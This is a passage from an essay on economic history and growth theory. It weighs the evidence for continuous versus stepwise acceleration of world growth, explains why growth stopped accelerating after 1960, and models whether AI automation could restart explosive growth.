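Garfinkel nevertheless ran the test, to see what the standard figures would imply if they were accurate. He fitted the continuous view's equation, in which the population growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power B, to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700. He found a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. Population rose about 150-fold over those years, so the growth rate could have done anything from falling by almost two-thirds to rising twelvefold. When he extended the data towards the present, B became clearly positive only around 1750.

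Because the data points are unevenly spaced, it is reasonable to give more weight to those that cover longer periods. With that weighting, B is clearly positive for most of the record. But this result depends on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when population hardly grew. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

Garfinkel also warned against reading too much into a positive B for the whole record. If growth had been zero until 1700 and 2% a year ever since, a regression on that history would also produce a clearly positive B, even though the growth rate changed only once. Roodman replied that Kremer had also checked whether his model's errors were independent of one another, a check that a badly wrong model will usually fail.

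Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel tested too narrow a hypothesis. Garfinkel's review tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, and his range excludes that value. But growth accelerates without limit for any B above zero, so rejecting 1 refutes Kremer's simplest model without refuting the continuous view. Roodman's own estimate of B for population is 0.56, just above the top of Garfinkel's range.

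Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had focused on B values of 0 and 1 because they are far enough apart to produce visibly different curves even in rough archaeological data. He added that with perfect data, he would count the years from 5000 BCE to 1700 as consistent with the hypothesis if B were not significantly below 0.5. His own regression starts in 10,000 BCE, and its range for B extends to 0.5. So even taken at face value, the standard figures since 10,000 BCE fit both no acceleration and nearly as much acceleration as Roodman estimates.

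### Running growth backwards from 1700

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on drafts of the review, thought that regressions on short intervals were unsuited to such noisy data. He preferred to compare average growth over very long periods.

Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, about what Roodman's series shows. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown by a factor of

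5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

The standard series shows about 49-fold growth over those 10,000 years. The old figures are bad, but Christiano doubts that they are wrong by a factor of several hundred. If he is right, growth must have been faster after year 0 than before it.

The weak point is the figure for year 0. If it is too low by half, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives

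2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

A factor of 100 is only about twice the standard figure, well within the possible error. Christiano therefore provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration.

Klein Goldewijk's margins of error lead to the same result for population. If the population in 1 CE was 294 million, the top of his range, it grew by an average of 0.04% a year both in the 10,000 years before and in the 1,700 years after.

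The long comparison has another limitation, which appears when the first ten millennia are split in two. The table uses Roodman's levels.

| Period | Population growth (% a year) | GWP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| 1–1700 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Nearly all the acceleration before 1700 comes from the first row. From 5000 BCE to 1700, the population growth rate barely changes. Hanson's farming mode doesn't begin to dominate until around 4700 BCE, so he would expect slow growth before then. Christiano's calculation is therefore evidence against steady growth since 10,000 BCE, but not against Hanson's dating.

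These figures are also hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration. A smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that passes through Roodman's GWP for 5000 BCE and for 1 CE reaches infinity around 770 CE. Actual growth slowed in the first millennium, so under this model the slowdown must have been bad luck. Christiano pointed out that discarding the figures for this period would also remove one of the two main pieces of evidence against his view. The other is the slowdown in recent decades.

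### Charcoal, genes and Chinese records

Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other remains that can be dated by their radioactive carbon. Archaeologists correct for older remains having had longer to decay, then use the number of dated finds from each century as a rough guide to how many people lived then.

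Garfinkel read the graphs in several of these regional studies, though he did no statistical analysis. Most show a huge rise in population within a short period, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed level or fell. Over the few thousand years around each rise, population grew about as fast as world population did from 1 to 1500 CE, according to the standard estimates. If that is right, the much larger world population of the Middle Ages grew no faster than the populations of these early farming regions.

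That comparison somewhat favours Garfinkel's conclusion, because it sets particular regions during their fastest growth against a world average. Farming took hold at different times in different places, so world growth in those earlier millennia would have been slower than growth in the regions then growing fastest.

Christiano had two further objections. When he simulated economies that accelerate continuously but with random shocks, individual histories often looked like the archaeologists' graphs, and two separate exponential curves fit them quite well. He also questioned whether "intensive agriculture" is defined independently of population growth. In most regions farming had begun earlier, and the date of the change seemed to have been chosen because population started rising then. Garfinkel wasn't sure that this was wrong.

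Garfinkel and Roodman both doubted the method, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. A jump in dated finds might just reflect new kinds of houses or hearths. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for choosing between the views. Roodman was more impressed and called this part of the review his favourite, because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

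Radiocarbon work since 2020 has not produced a world series that could replace the standard one. Archaeologists studying hunter-gatherers in Texas, for example, have described populations growing in waves, at a rate that depends on how densely people already live. These waves involve feedback from population size, as Kremer's theory does, but they also level off, so they look more like Garfinkel's irregular growth under a ceiling than like a single smooth curve.

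Genetic evidence proved less useful. Geneticists can estimate a population's past "effective size" from how much its members' genes differ today. One commenter explained that for humans this number is only about 10,000 and can fall while the total population rises. For example, if a farming people wipes out a neighbouring group and settles its land, the total population may soon be larger than before but less genetically diverse. Garfinkel had hoped that changes in effective size would roughly follow changes in total population, but agreed that they probably don't.

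The same problem affects an interesting challenge to Kremer. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, infers from genetic diversity that sub-Saharan Africa had more people than Eurasia or the Americas for most of human history. Yet farming began later there than anywhere else. If both claims are correct, the largest population did not lead in technology, contrary to what Kremer found when he compared regions cut off by rising seas. But the first claim depends on genetic diversity being a good guide to population size.

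China has unusually long written records, and Christiano considered its population series the only one in the review that might be informative by itself. He expected Roodman's model to fit the Chinese data better than a series of exponentials, after allowing for errors and random swings, but he didn't report running the comparison. Garfinkel thought all the data except the radiocarbon data were probably close to uninformative. He recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

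### English wages and the date when growth began

England has better records than almost anywhere else. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. They relied mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for these centuries. The simplest version of their method starts from the wage that farmers would pay when land is fixed:

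Real wage = (1 − α) × productivity × (land / workers)^α

If population rises and nothing else changes, each worker has less land and wages fall. The number α determines how far they fall. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the Black Death caused most of the change between them, gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62%. Any change in wages that population can't explain counts as a change in productivity.

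The population of England halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Both changes then reversed, and by 1630 population and wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown between 1300 and 1630, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which can happen in this model only if productivity is growing.

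Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600. Their estimates of productivity growth after 1600 depend on the version of the model. In the fuller versions, capital and the declining importance of land in production account for part of the rise, so productivity accounts for less of it.

| Version | Before 1600 (% a decade) | From 1600 (% a decade) | Early industrial period (% a decade) |
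|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Draft of March 2023 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Revision of September 2024 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600 in all of the models, but this date is uncertain. In the simple model, there is a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

Centuries of zero growth before a start near 1600 would count against continuous acceleration, but the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out very slow growth in that period. Kremer's figures have world population growing by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. In a Malthusian economy, productivity grows at α times that rate, or about 0.4% a decade. This is well within the range that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate in their simple model for English productivity growth before 1600, which runs from −1% to 2% a decade.

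The size of the change is harder to explain with Kremer's theory, which implies that productivity growth should rise roughly in line with world population. World population increased by less than half between 1500 and 1700, while the best estimate of productivity growth in England rose from zero to at least 2% a decade. But in the simple model, growth could have been as high as 2% a decade before the break and as low as 2% after it. The method also can't detect a gradual acceleration, because it assumes steady average growth interrupted by exactly two breaks, one of them fixed at 1810.

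Other reconstructions of the same economy disagree. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen found that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% over those years. Stephen Broadberry and others estimated that British output per person had been growing slowly since 1270. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi support the later date. They found that the share of workers in agriculture began a long decline around 1600, and that output per worker started to rise in farming, industry and services at about the same time.

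Part of the disagreement would remain even if the records were complete. Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, noted in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that measured growth depends on which goods one prices. According to Clark's figures, until the nineteenth century a farm labourer who bought what medieval labourers bought was no better off than they had been. Someone with the tastes of a middle-class American today would have seen steady improvement since about 1500.

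### From one country to the world

Before the Black Death, England had perhaps one or two percent of the world's people, so its productivity could stand still while the world's rose, or the reverse. Historians study England so closely because it industrialized first, which also makes it an unusual choice. Growth could start suddenly there while world growth rose smoothly, if other countries followed at different times. Christiano similarly thought that sudden changes in the world total usually come from a small, fast-growing group becoming a large part of the whole.

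Two centuries of growth in one country can also be temporary. In the English model, population takes more than a hundred years to recover half of its losses from a plague. If productivity grows for a time, wages can therefore stay well above their usual level for centuries before slowly sinking back. Historians call such episodes efflorescences. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200 under the Song dynasty, and Garfinkel doubted that Europe's growth of about 50% between 1500 and 1700 was unusual by comparison. An observer in 1700 could not have known from England's growth up to then that it would last.

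English evidence makes it hard to believe the strong claims that growth was rising steadily everywhere for centuries before 1600, or that it began with factories around 1800. But it doesn't show whether world growth was constant, irregular or rising very slowly before England's growth took off.

### When the figures cannot decide

Because the evidence is so thin, the choice depends heavily on which view seemed more plausible beforehand. Christiano favoured continuous acceleration because it has fewer adjustable numbers. A model with three eras needs a speed for each era and a date for each change. These extra numbers make it easier to fit the data, but they also divide the model's initial probability among more possibilities. With ten possible dates and ten possible speeds for a new era, each combination starts with about a hundredth of the model's total probability.

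He added that people take the three-era model seriously only because the farming and industrial revolutions are familiar stories. Someone who rejects ancient population figures as guesswork should be equally suspicious of those stories.

Garfinkel answered that hunter-gatherer, farming and industrial economies differ in kind. He thinks human evolution may have driven much of the growth among hunter-gatherers, who could not accumulate much capital while moving from place to place. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and slowly improving their methods. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organized research. He found it surprising that one equation with a few fixed numbers should describe all three.

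Christiano agreed about farming. If people get food by both finding and growing it, total growth can change quickly when the part they grow overtakes the part they find. He was less persuaded about industry, because a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely unless they all had a reason to happen together. If each happened at its own time, growth would have risen gradually.

Garfinkel replied that most of these changes did happen within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. Allen's account of high wages and cheap coal, for instance, begins with an expansion of trade that raised those wages. Energy figures that Bouscasse and colleagues take from Wrigley support a slower version of this story, in which a fundamental change took three centuries. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92% in 1850.

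They also disagreed about why industry began in Britain when China had some thirty times as many people. Garfinkel thought this suggested that something other than the number of potential inventors was limiting growth. He attributed the surge in China's population after 1500 mostly to maize, potatoes and larger markets, and cited estimates that its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano regarded a gap of a few centuries as ordinary noise on the scale of ten thousand years, and thought China might well have been growing quickly again within another five hundred years.

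This reply protects the continuous view, but if five centuries count as noise, the theory predicts little about when any particular economy will take off, and very little in the record before 1800 could refute it. Garfinkel thought a single transition and noisy acceleration were about equally plausible.

### What survives if the old figures are badly wrong

Some conclusions don't depend on the disputed figures. One is that growth in modern times was much faster than the average over the farming age, however much it varied within that age. Even if only 1,000 people had been alive in 10,000 BCE, an absurdly low number, population would have needed to grow by an average of only 0.11% a year to reach about 600 million by 1700. Between 1700 and 1820 it grew more than four times as fast.

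Population growth must also have sped up at least once before the modern acceleration. If there were 1,000 people in 100,000 BCE and 8 million in 10,000 BCE, the population grew by an average of only 0.01% a year. The true rate was probably even lower, because the first figure is chosen to be low and the second is twice the standard estimate. From 10,000 BCE to 1700, the average was nearly four times higher, even starting from 8 million. Anyone who treats the modern acceleration as unique has to explain this earlier one. They could argue that farming changed how many people the land could feed, while industry changed how fast people improved their methods.

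Nobody can tell from present evidence whether world growth accelerated or stayed flat between these two rises, from 5000 BCE to 1500. In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says the record fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, but ambiguously. He suggests that perfect information might show a mixture, with some periods of steady acceleration and others that look like separate growth modes.

We can safely conclude that B is positive over the last 12,000 years as a whole, since two large rises in the growth rate are enough to make it so. But it is uncertain whether B is positive within the farming age, the period for which the continuous-acceleration view makes its most distinctive prediction.

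## Why world growth stopped accelerating after about 1960

The doubts about ancient figures matter much less after 1950, when statisticians could draw on modern censuses and national accounts. World growth peaked at 5.0% a year in the 1960s. By 2019 world output was almost nine times its 1960 level, but it was growing more slowly. On the continuous view, growth should have kept speeding up as the world economy got larger.

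### The size of the shortfall

Roodman's median date for infinite output, 2047, gives a quick way to measure the miss. The number of years until infinity is 1 / (B × present growth rate), so an explosion 28 years after 2019 implies

Growth in 2019 = 1 / (0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

Actual growth averaged 3.6% between 2010 and 2019, a little over half of that. This arithmetic is approximate and ignores random shocks and the constant term in Roodman's equation.

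The table makes the same kind of comparison for each decade. The implied rates come from applying Roodman's fitted equation to actual output at the start of each period, again without shocks or the constant term.

| Period | Implied growth (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 1960–70 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1970–80 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
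| 2000–10 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 2010–19 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Growth was more than twice the implied rate in the 1950s and 1960s and did not fall below that rate until the 1980s, about twenty years after growth stopped accelerating.

Roodman's own checks show the same pattern. In the tests that placed nineteenth-century output above the 90th percentile of his predictions, all four observations since 1990 are low in the predicted range. When he fits the model to the whole series, output rises through that range from 1820 to 1913, but the seven observations from 1960 to 2019 fall successively lower in it. Seven independent observations would fall in descending order about once in 5,000 tries, although choosing the starting date after seeing the data makes this less striking.

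Poor measurement of new products is unlikely to explain the gap. Even De Long's adjustment is too small to account for it, and nineteenth-century figures miss new goods too.

### When more output stopped meaning more people

The main explanation is that the theory of acceleration is sound, but one of its conditions no longer holds. Before the demographic transition, extra output led to more people and so to more ideas. Afterwards, it went into higher living standards and machines such as tractors, which can replace farmhands but can't invent anything. The blogger Scott Alexander brought this explanation to a wide audience in an essay based on a conversation with Christiano.

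Population data support the timing. If population grows hyperbolically, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero on the date when the curve predicts an infinite population. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* uses this test and finds that von Foerster's type of curve describes population growth very well for about 290 years, until a different pattern took over about 60 years ago. When population growth peaked in 1968, 1 divided by the growth rate was about 48 years, and it has since doubled instead of falling toward zero. Because the test uses smoothed data, the close early fit is weaker evidence than the later break.

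Falling birth rates reduce world growth directly, because fewer people join the workforce. This effect is too small to explain the shortfall by itself. Population grew by 1.2% a year between 2010 and 2019. If it had grown at the 1968 rate, the world economy would have grown by about 4.5% a year, still far below the 7.4% in the table.

Population would have had to grow by about 5% a year, doubling every 14 years, to close the whole gap. If mothers were 25 on average, that would take almost seven surviving children per woman. Alexander also points out that there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Growth that depended on a rising birth rate would therefore have stopped accelerating eventually, even if couples had kept wanting large families.

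### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

Lower birth rates also affect growth indirectly, because they eventually reduce the number of people who could become researchers. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, describes how technology depends on that number:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it rises in a year.
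- L is the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.
- δ is a constant that converts research into progress, and has nothing to do with the δ in Roodman's equation.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

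g = δ × L^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λ × n and A^β grows at β × g. Setting these equal gives

g = λn / β

The growth rate of technology converges to λn/β. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort, so growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth speeds up. A one-time increase in the number of researchers therefore raises growth only temporarily.

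Suppose λ is 1, β is 3.1 and the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, or grows by 5.3% a year. Technology then grows by 5.3 / 3.1, or 1.7% a year. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers stops growing, either gradually over 50 years or all at once.

| Years from now | Technology growth if researchers keep increasing by 5.3% a year (%) | If their growth falls steadily to zero over 50 years (%) | If their number stops growing at once (%) |
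|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but each further gain takes longer. After a century, technology is 1.8 times its starting level, compared with about 5.5 times if the number of researchers had kept growing.

In this theory, growth can keep accelerating only if n keeps rising. In a Malthusian economy, n rises until family size stops increasing with output. Growth can then level off even while the number of researchers is still increasing quickly.

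### How much harder ideas have become

The numbers in that example come from American data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. If growth stays level while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that the pattern extends beyond semiconductors, and mentions crop yields.

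Research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, according to a summary quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The estimate of 3.1 for β comes from the same American record, so the 1.7% growth in the example is not independent evidence for the theory.

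At that value of β, each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers produces between an eighth and a ninth as much percentage growth as before. The estimate of β depends on how one measures research effort. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Roodman adjusts the same spending for consumer prices instead and gets a β of 4.0.

If productivity grows by addition, as Philippon argues, percentage growth per researcher would fall even if each researcher contributed as much as before. But the amount added to American productivity each year has stayed about the same since 1947 while research effort has multiplied, so each researcher adds less in absolute terms too.

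Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results and complementary evidence from other papers. Further improvement now takes more research effort than it used to in very different fields, although the pattern may not be universal, as the "mostly" in the title indicates.

Ideas may not always have become harder to find at this rate. From his fit to 12,000 years of gross world product (GWP), Roodman infers that a given research budget produced roughly the same improvement throughout, whereas his American figures show a steep fall since 1930. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years, but sees no clear trend over the longer period. His long-run figure is indirect, because he derives it from the scale effect B rather than from records of research.

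In the version of Kremer's model where α is two-thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology. If the number of researchers grows with population and λ is 1, growth accelerates only when β is below 3. The American estimate of β is 3.1, just above that limit. If ideas had always been this hard to find, then in this model population growth alone would not have produced the long acceleration. Either ideas became harder to find later, or growing stocks of capital and skills also contributed, as they do in Roodman's fuller model.

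### Why American growth stayed steady

If the number of researchers had grown only as fast as the American population, growth should have slowed a lot. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the fourfold fall in population growth since the 1820s would eventually have cut technology growth from 0.9% a year to 0.2%. Instead, output per person kept growing by about 1.7% a year.

Part of the answer is that research effort grew much faster than the population. Bloom and colleagues attribute steady exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling research productivity. If research effort grows 5.3% a year and population 0.7%, the other 4.6 percentage points must come from putting a larger share of people and money into research.

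The share of workers doing research cannot rise forever. If one worker in a hundred did research and that share rose by 4.6% a year, every worker would be a researcher after about a century. Once the share stopped rising, research could grow no faster than the workforce. American growth may therefore look like a steady state when it is a long transition to slower growth.

The American population is also the wrong measure of how many people produce new ideas, because Americans can use inventions from anywhere. World population growth was still rising until 1968. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) describes a long-standing doubt about whether evidence from a single country was misleading, particularly while world growth was rising. It finds the new evidence from individual industries more convincing, because research effort had to rise there too.

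These explanations show how growth could have stayed steady, but not why a larger research effort offset both slower population growth and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas so closely for so long. The steadiness may be partly a coincidence. Falling birth rates also can't be the whole explanation, because American output per person was already growing at about its later average rate in the nineteenth century, when the population was growing quickly. The demographic transition can help explain why world growth stopped accelerating, but it did not end an earlier acceleration in the United States.

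### Refutation, broken link or pause

There are at least three possible explanations for why growth has not accelerated since about 1960. The continuous view may be wrong, one of the links it depends on may no longer hold, or the acceleration may be in a long pause.

If the theory is wrong, there must be another reason why growth sped up for several centuries before the 1960s. The single-transition models can explain that acceleration, but they must also account for why many more researchers have not produced faster growth. The obvious answer is that ideas have become harder to find.

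The modern record refutes the simplest version of Kremer's model, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. World population nearly quintupled between 1900 and 2019, but growth per person in the leading economies hardly changed. Falling birth rates don't explain the mismatch, because population kept rising even as its growth slowed. To fit the record, the model also needs the assumption that ideas get harder to find.

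The slowdown may be a pause. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and says it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a "century-scale pause." Strong postwar growth also makes the recent record look less bad. If the world had followed his fitted equation from 1950, again without shocks, output would have reached about $33 trillion in 2019. It reached $73.6 trillion. But the world economy is now growing more slowly than the equation implies for its present size.

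That is still a serious problem for the theory, which predicts that a larger economy should grow faster however it became large. The pause is also long by the measure that matters in the continuous view, which is how much the economy has grown. Output doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019, a fifth of all its doublings since 10,000 BCE. It did not double at all during the first millennium CE. Three doublings should have made growth more than three times as fast, but growth slowed. Random shocks also ought to push growth up as often as down, so a pause this long needs another explanation.

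*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues for the broken-link explanation, in which the same theory, combined with the demographic transition, explains both the long acceleration and 150 years of constant growth per person at the frontier.

This explanation was partly available beforehand, which matters because supporters of any failed theory can save it by saying that conditions have changed. The link from output to population was a central part of Malthus's theory, and von Foerster and his colleagues wrote in 1960 that lower birth rates could prevent the doomsday they predicted. Birth records also show that the link broke, so we don't have to infer it from the growth slowdown. The order of events in the leading economies roughly fits too. English birth rates began to fall in the 1870s, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly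 constant rate since about 1900.

Other parts of the explanation came later. By the time Kremer showed that an extended model could produce both the acceleration and its end, population growth had been slowing for more than two decades. The explanation also depends on ideas getting harder to find, and on a rising share of people working in research to account for why American growth did not slow sooner. Given enough freedom to choose how fast each of these factors changes, a modeler could make the theory fit rising, steady or falling growth.

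The best defence against that charge is that the semi-endogenous equation makes predictions that could prove false. If research effort grows more slowly for several decades, frontier growth should slow too. If growth stays near 1.7% anyway, that would be evidence against the theory, unless research has become more productive for a reason we can measure separately. The equation also implies that growth could accelerate again if rising output once more funded faster growth in the number of researchers, whether human or machine.

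## Whether AI could let output expand its own workforce again

After birth rates fell, extra output stopped increasing the number of people who could work or invent. Davidson argues that AI could restore this link. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, people could use extra output to build more machines, and the workforce would again grow with the economy.

Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labour was also accumulable before the demographic transition. He imagines Google announcing robots that do any human job for less than a person costs. Total labour would then be the number of people plus the number of robots, and investors could build as many robots as they could afford.

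He reaches the same result by treating AI as capital. Making more laptops raises a country's output until everyone has one, after which extra laptops add nothing because nobody is free to use them. If people could also build AI workers to use them, extra capital would stay productive. With this change, many of the models that economists use to explain steady growth since 1900 predict acceleration instead. The machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people, but automation has to keep spreading to new tasks. Automating a fixed set of tasks gives only a temporary boost.

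### Whether harder ideas cancel the effect

Ideas have become harder to find, so a growing AI workforce might achieve less and less. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for growth to accelerate anyway:

λ/β + d > 1

In the idea equation, λ measures how much additional researchers add to the production of ideas, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new term, d, measures how much output rises when people increase every input that can be accumulated while technology stays the same. If doubling those inputs doubles output, d is 1.

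Bloom and colleagues' American data give a λ/β of about 0.32. If investment and research spending both grow by 10% a year, technology eventually grows by 3.2% a year, and output by 3.2% plus d times 10%.

- If people can accumulate only capital, d is about 0.3, because roughly 70% of income pays for labour. Output grows by 6.2%, too little to keep investment growing at 10%, so growth slows.
- If AI can replace all labour, d is about 1. Output grows by 13.2%, which pays for faster growth in investment the next time round, so growth accelerates.

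The threshold is d = 0.68. AI therefore doesn't need to make ideas easier to find, as long as investment can increase most of the inputs the economy needs.

### AI labour in the idea equation

A narrower loop could operate within AI research, with AI systems improving the software that runs them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual way to model it. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and C for the amount of computing. The AI research workforce is then

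L = C × A

Putting this into the idea equation, Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), gives

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

More efficient software means more AI researchers, which adds λ to the exponent. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and software improves at an accelerating rate even when nobody adds computers. The table assumes that λ is 1, computing stays fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

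| β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Length of the first five doublings (years) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | infinite after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83, 4 | slower and slower growth |

With the economy-wide β of 3.1, the exponent would be −1.1, and each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. But ideas have not become harder to find at the same pace everywhere. Davidson cites estimates equivalent to a β of 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software, which put the exponent near 1.8. Each estimate relies on a single measure of performance and on data at least six years old. Still, they show that a high economy-wide β is not enough to predict what would happen in AI research.

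The equation for the workforce is more questionable. It treats a thousand copies of a weak AI researcher as equal to one researcher a thousand times as productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. Its alternative model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently AI does them, so greater efficiency can't make up for a task AI can't do at all.

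A fixed supply of computing is also a tighter limit than the equation implies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers need computers to run experiments and data to train new systems. If more AI researchers shared the same computers, they might spend more of their time waiting for results.

### How fast an AI workforce could grow

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask what would happen if technology stopped improving altogether. In their model, people invest in ordinary capital and in AI workers, and growth exceeds 30% a year if

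Cost of one AI worker ≤ (savings rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

At a savings rate of 20%, the cost limit is about $15,000. Combining 2023 hardware prices with an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second gives a cost of almost the same amount, in which case explosive growth would need only an ordinary savings rate.

The result depends heavily on that estimate. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produce. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold increase in cost would be offset in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost about $100,000.

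Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine objections. They think it "unlikely" that regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or faulty statistics would prevent explosive growth. They think the other four are "very unlikely" to prevent it: research becoming harder, a preference for human workers, the modest effect of past technologies, and physical limits.

Nine objections that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth could still be likely to prevent it together. For illustration, if the first five each had a 15% chance of preventing it and the other four a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none of them did would be only 36%. The objections are probably not independent, because large numbers of capable AI systems, if they are good at solving problems, should help people get around several obstacles at once. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude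 that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. Their estimate is a judgement, not the output of a model.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort is growing less than 5% a year. The computing used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Taking these and other trends together, they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. They expect growth in overall research effort to jump once the two totals are comparable, leading to at least a century's worth of technological progress in the following decade.

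A century of progress in a decade means technology growing by about 17% a year instead of 1.7%. The idea equation, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, gives a rough estimate that research effort would have to grow by about 53% a year. No human workforce could grow nearly that fast, but AI computing has recently grown much faster. The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that AI can replace every kind of research work. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

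Epoch AI, a research group, later combined the main parts of the argument in its GATE model (2025). In the model, investment in computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output and so pays for further investment. The model also includes the cost of adjusting investment quickly, which simpler versions of the argument leave out.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Most economists who doubt the argument expect some work to remain slow. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines made bread and cheese very quickly but a person still had to put them together, sandwiches could be made only as fast as that person worked.

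The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks whole economies work this way. As some goods become cheap, spending shifts to whatever remains scarce, and progress there increasingly determines overall growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent, because abundant food is cheap. The cost of computing has fallen even faster, but productivity growth in the whole economy has, if anything, slowed.

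Jones calculates that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold rise. The gap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Davidson sets it at two-thirds. If workers could move freely from the automated tasks to the rest, output would at least double whatever the elasticity, because the same workforce would be doing half as many tasks. Jones must therefore be leaving out at least part of that movement.

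Erdil and Besiroglu allow workers and other inputs to move. The table applies their formula with an elasticity of one-half, near the low end of the estimates they cite for capital and labour. It assumes that AI takes over one percent of the original tasks each year and does them at no cost.

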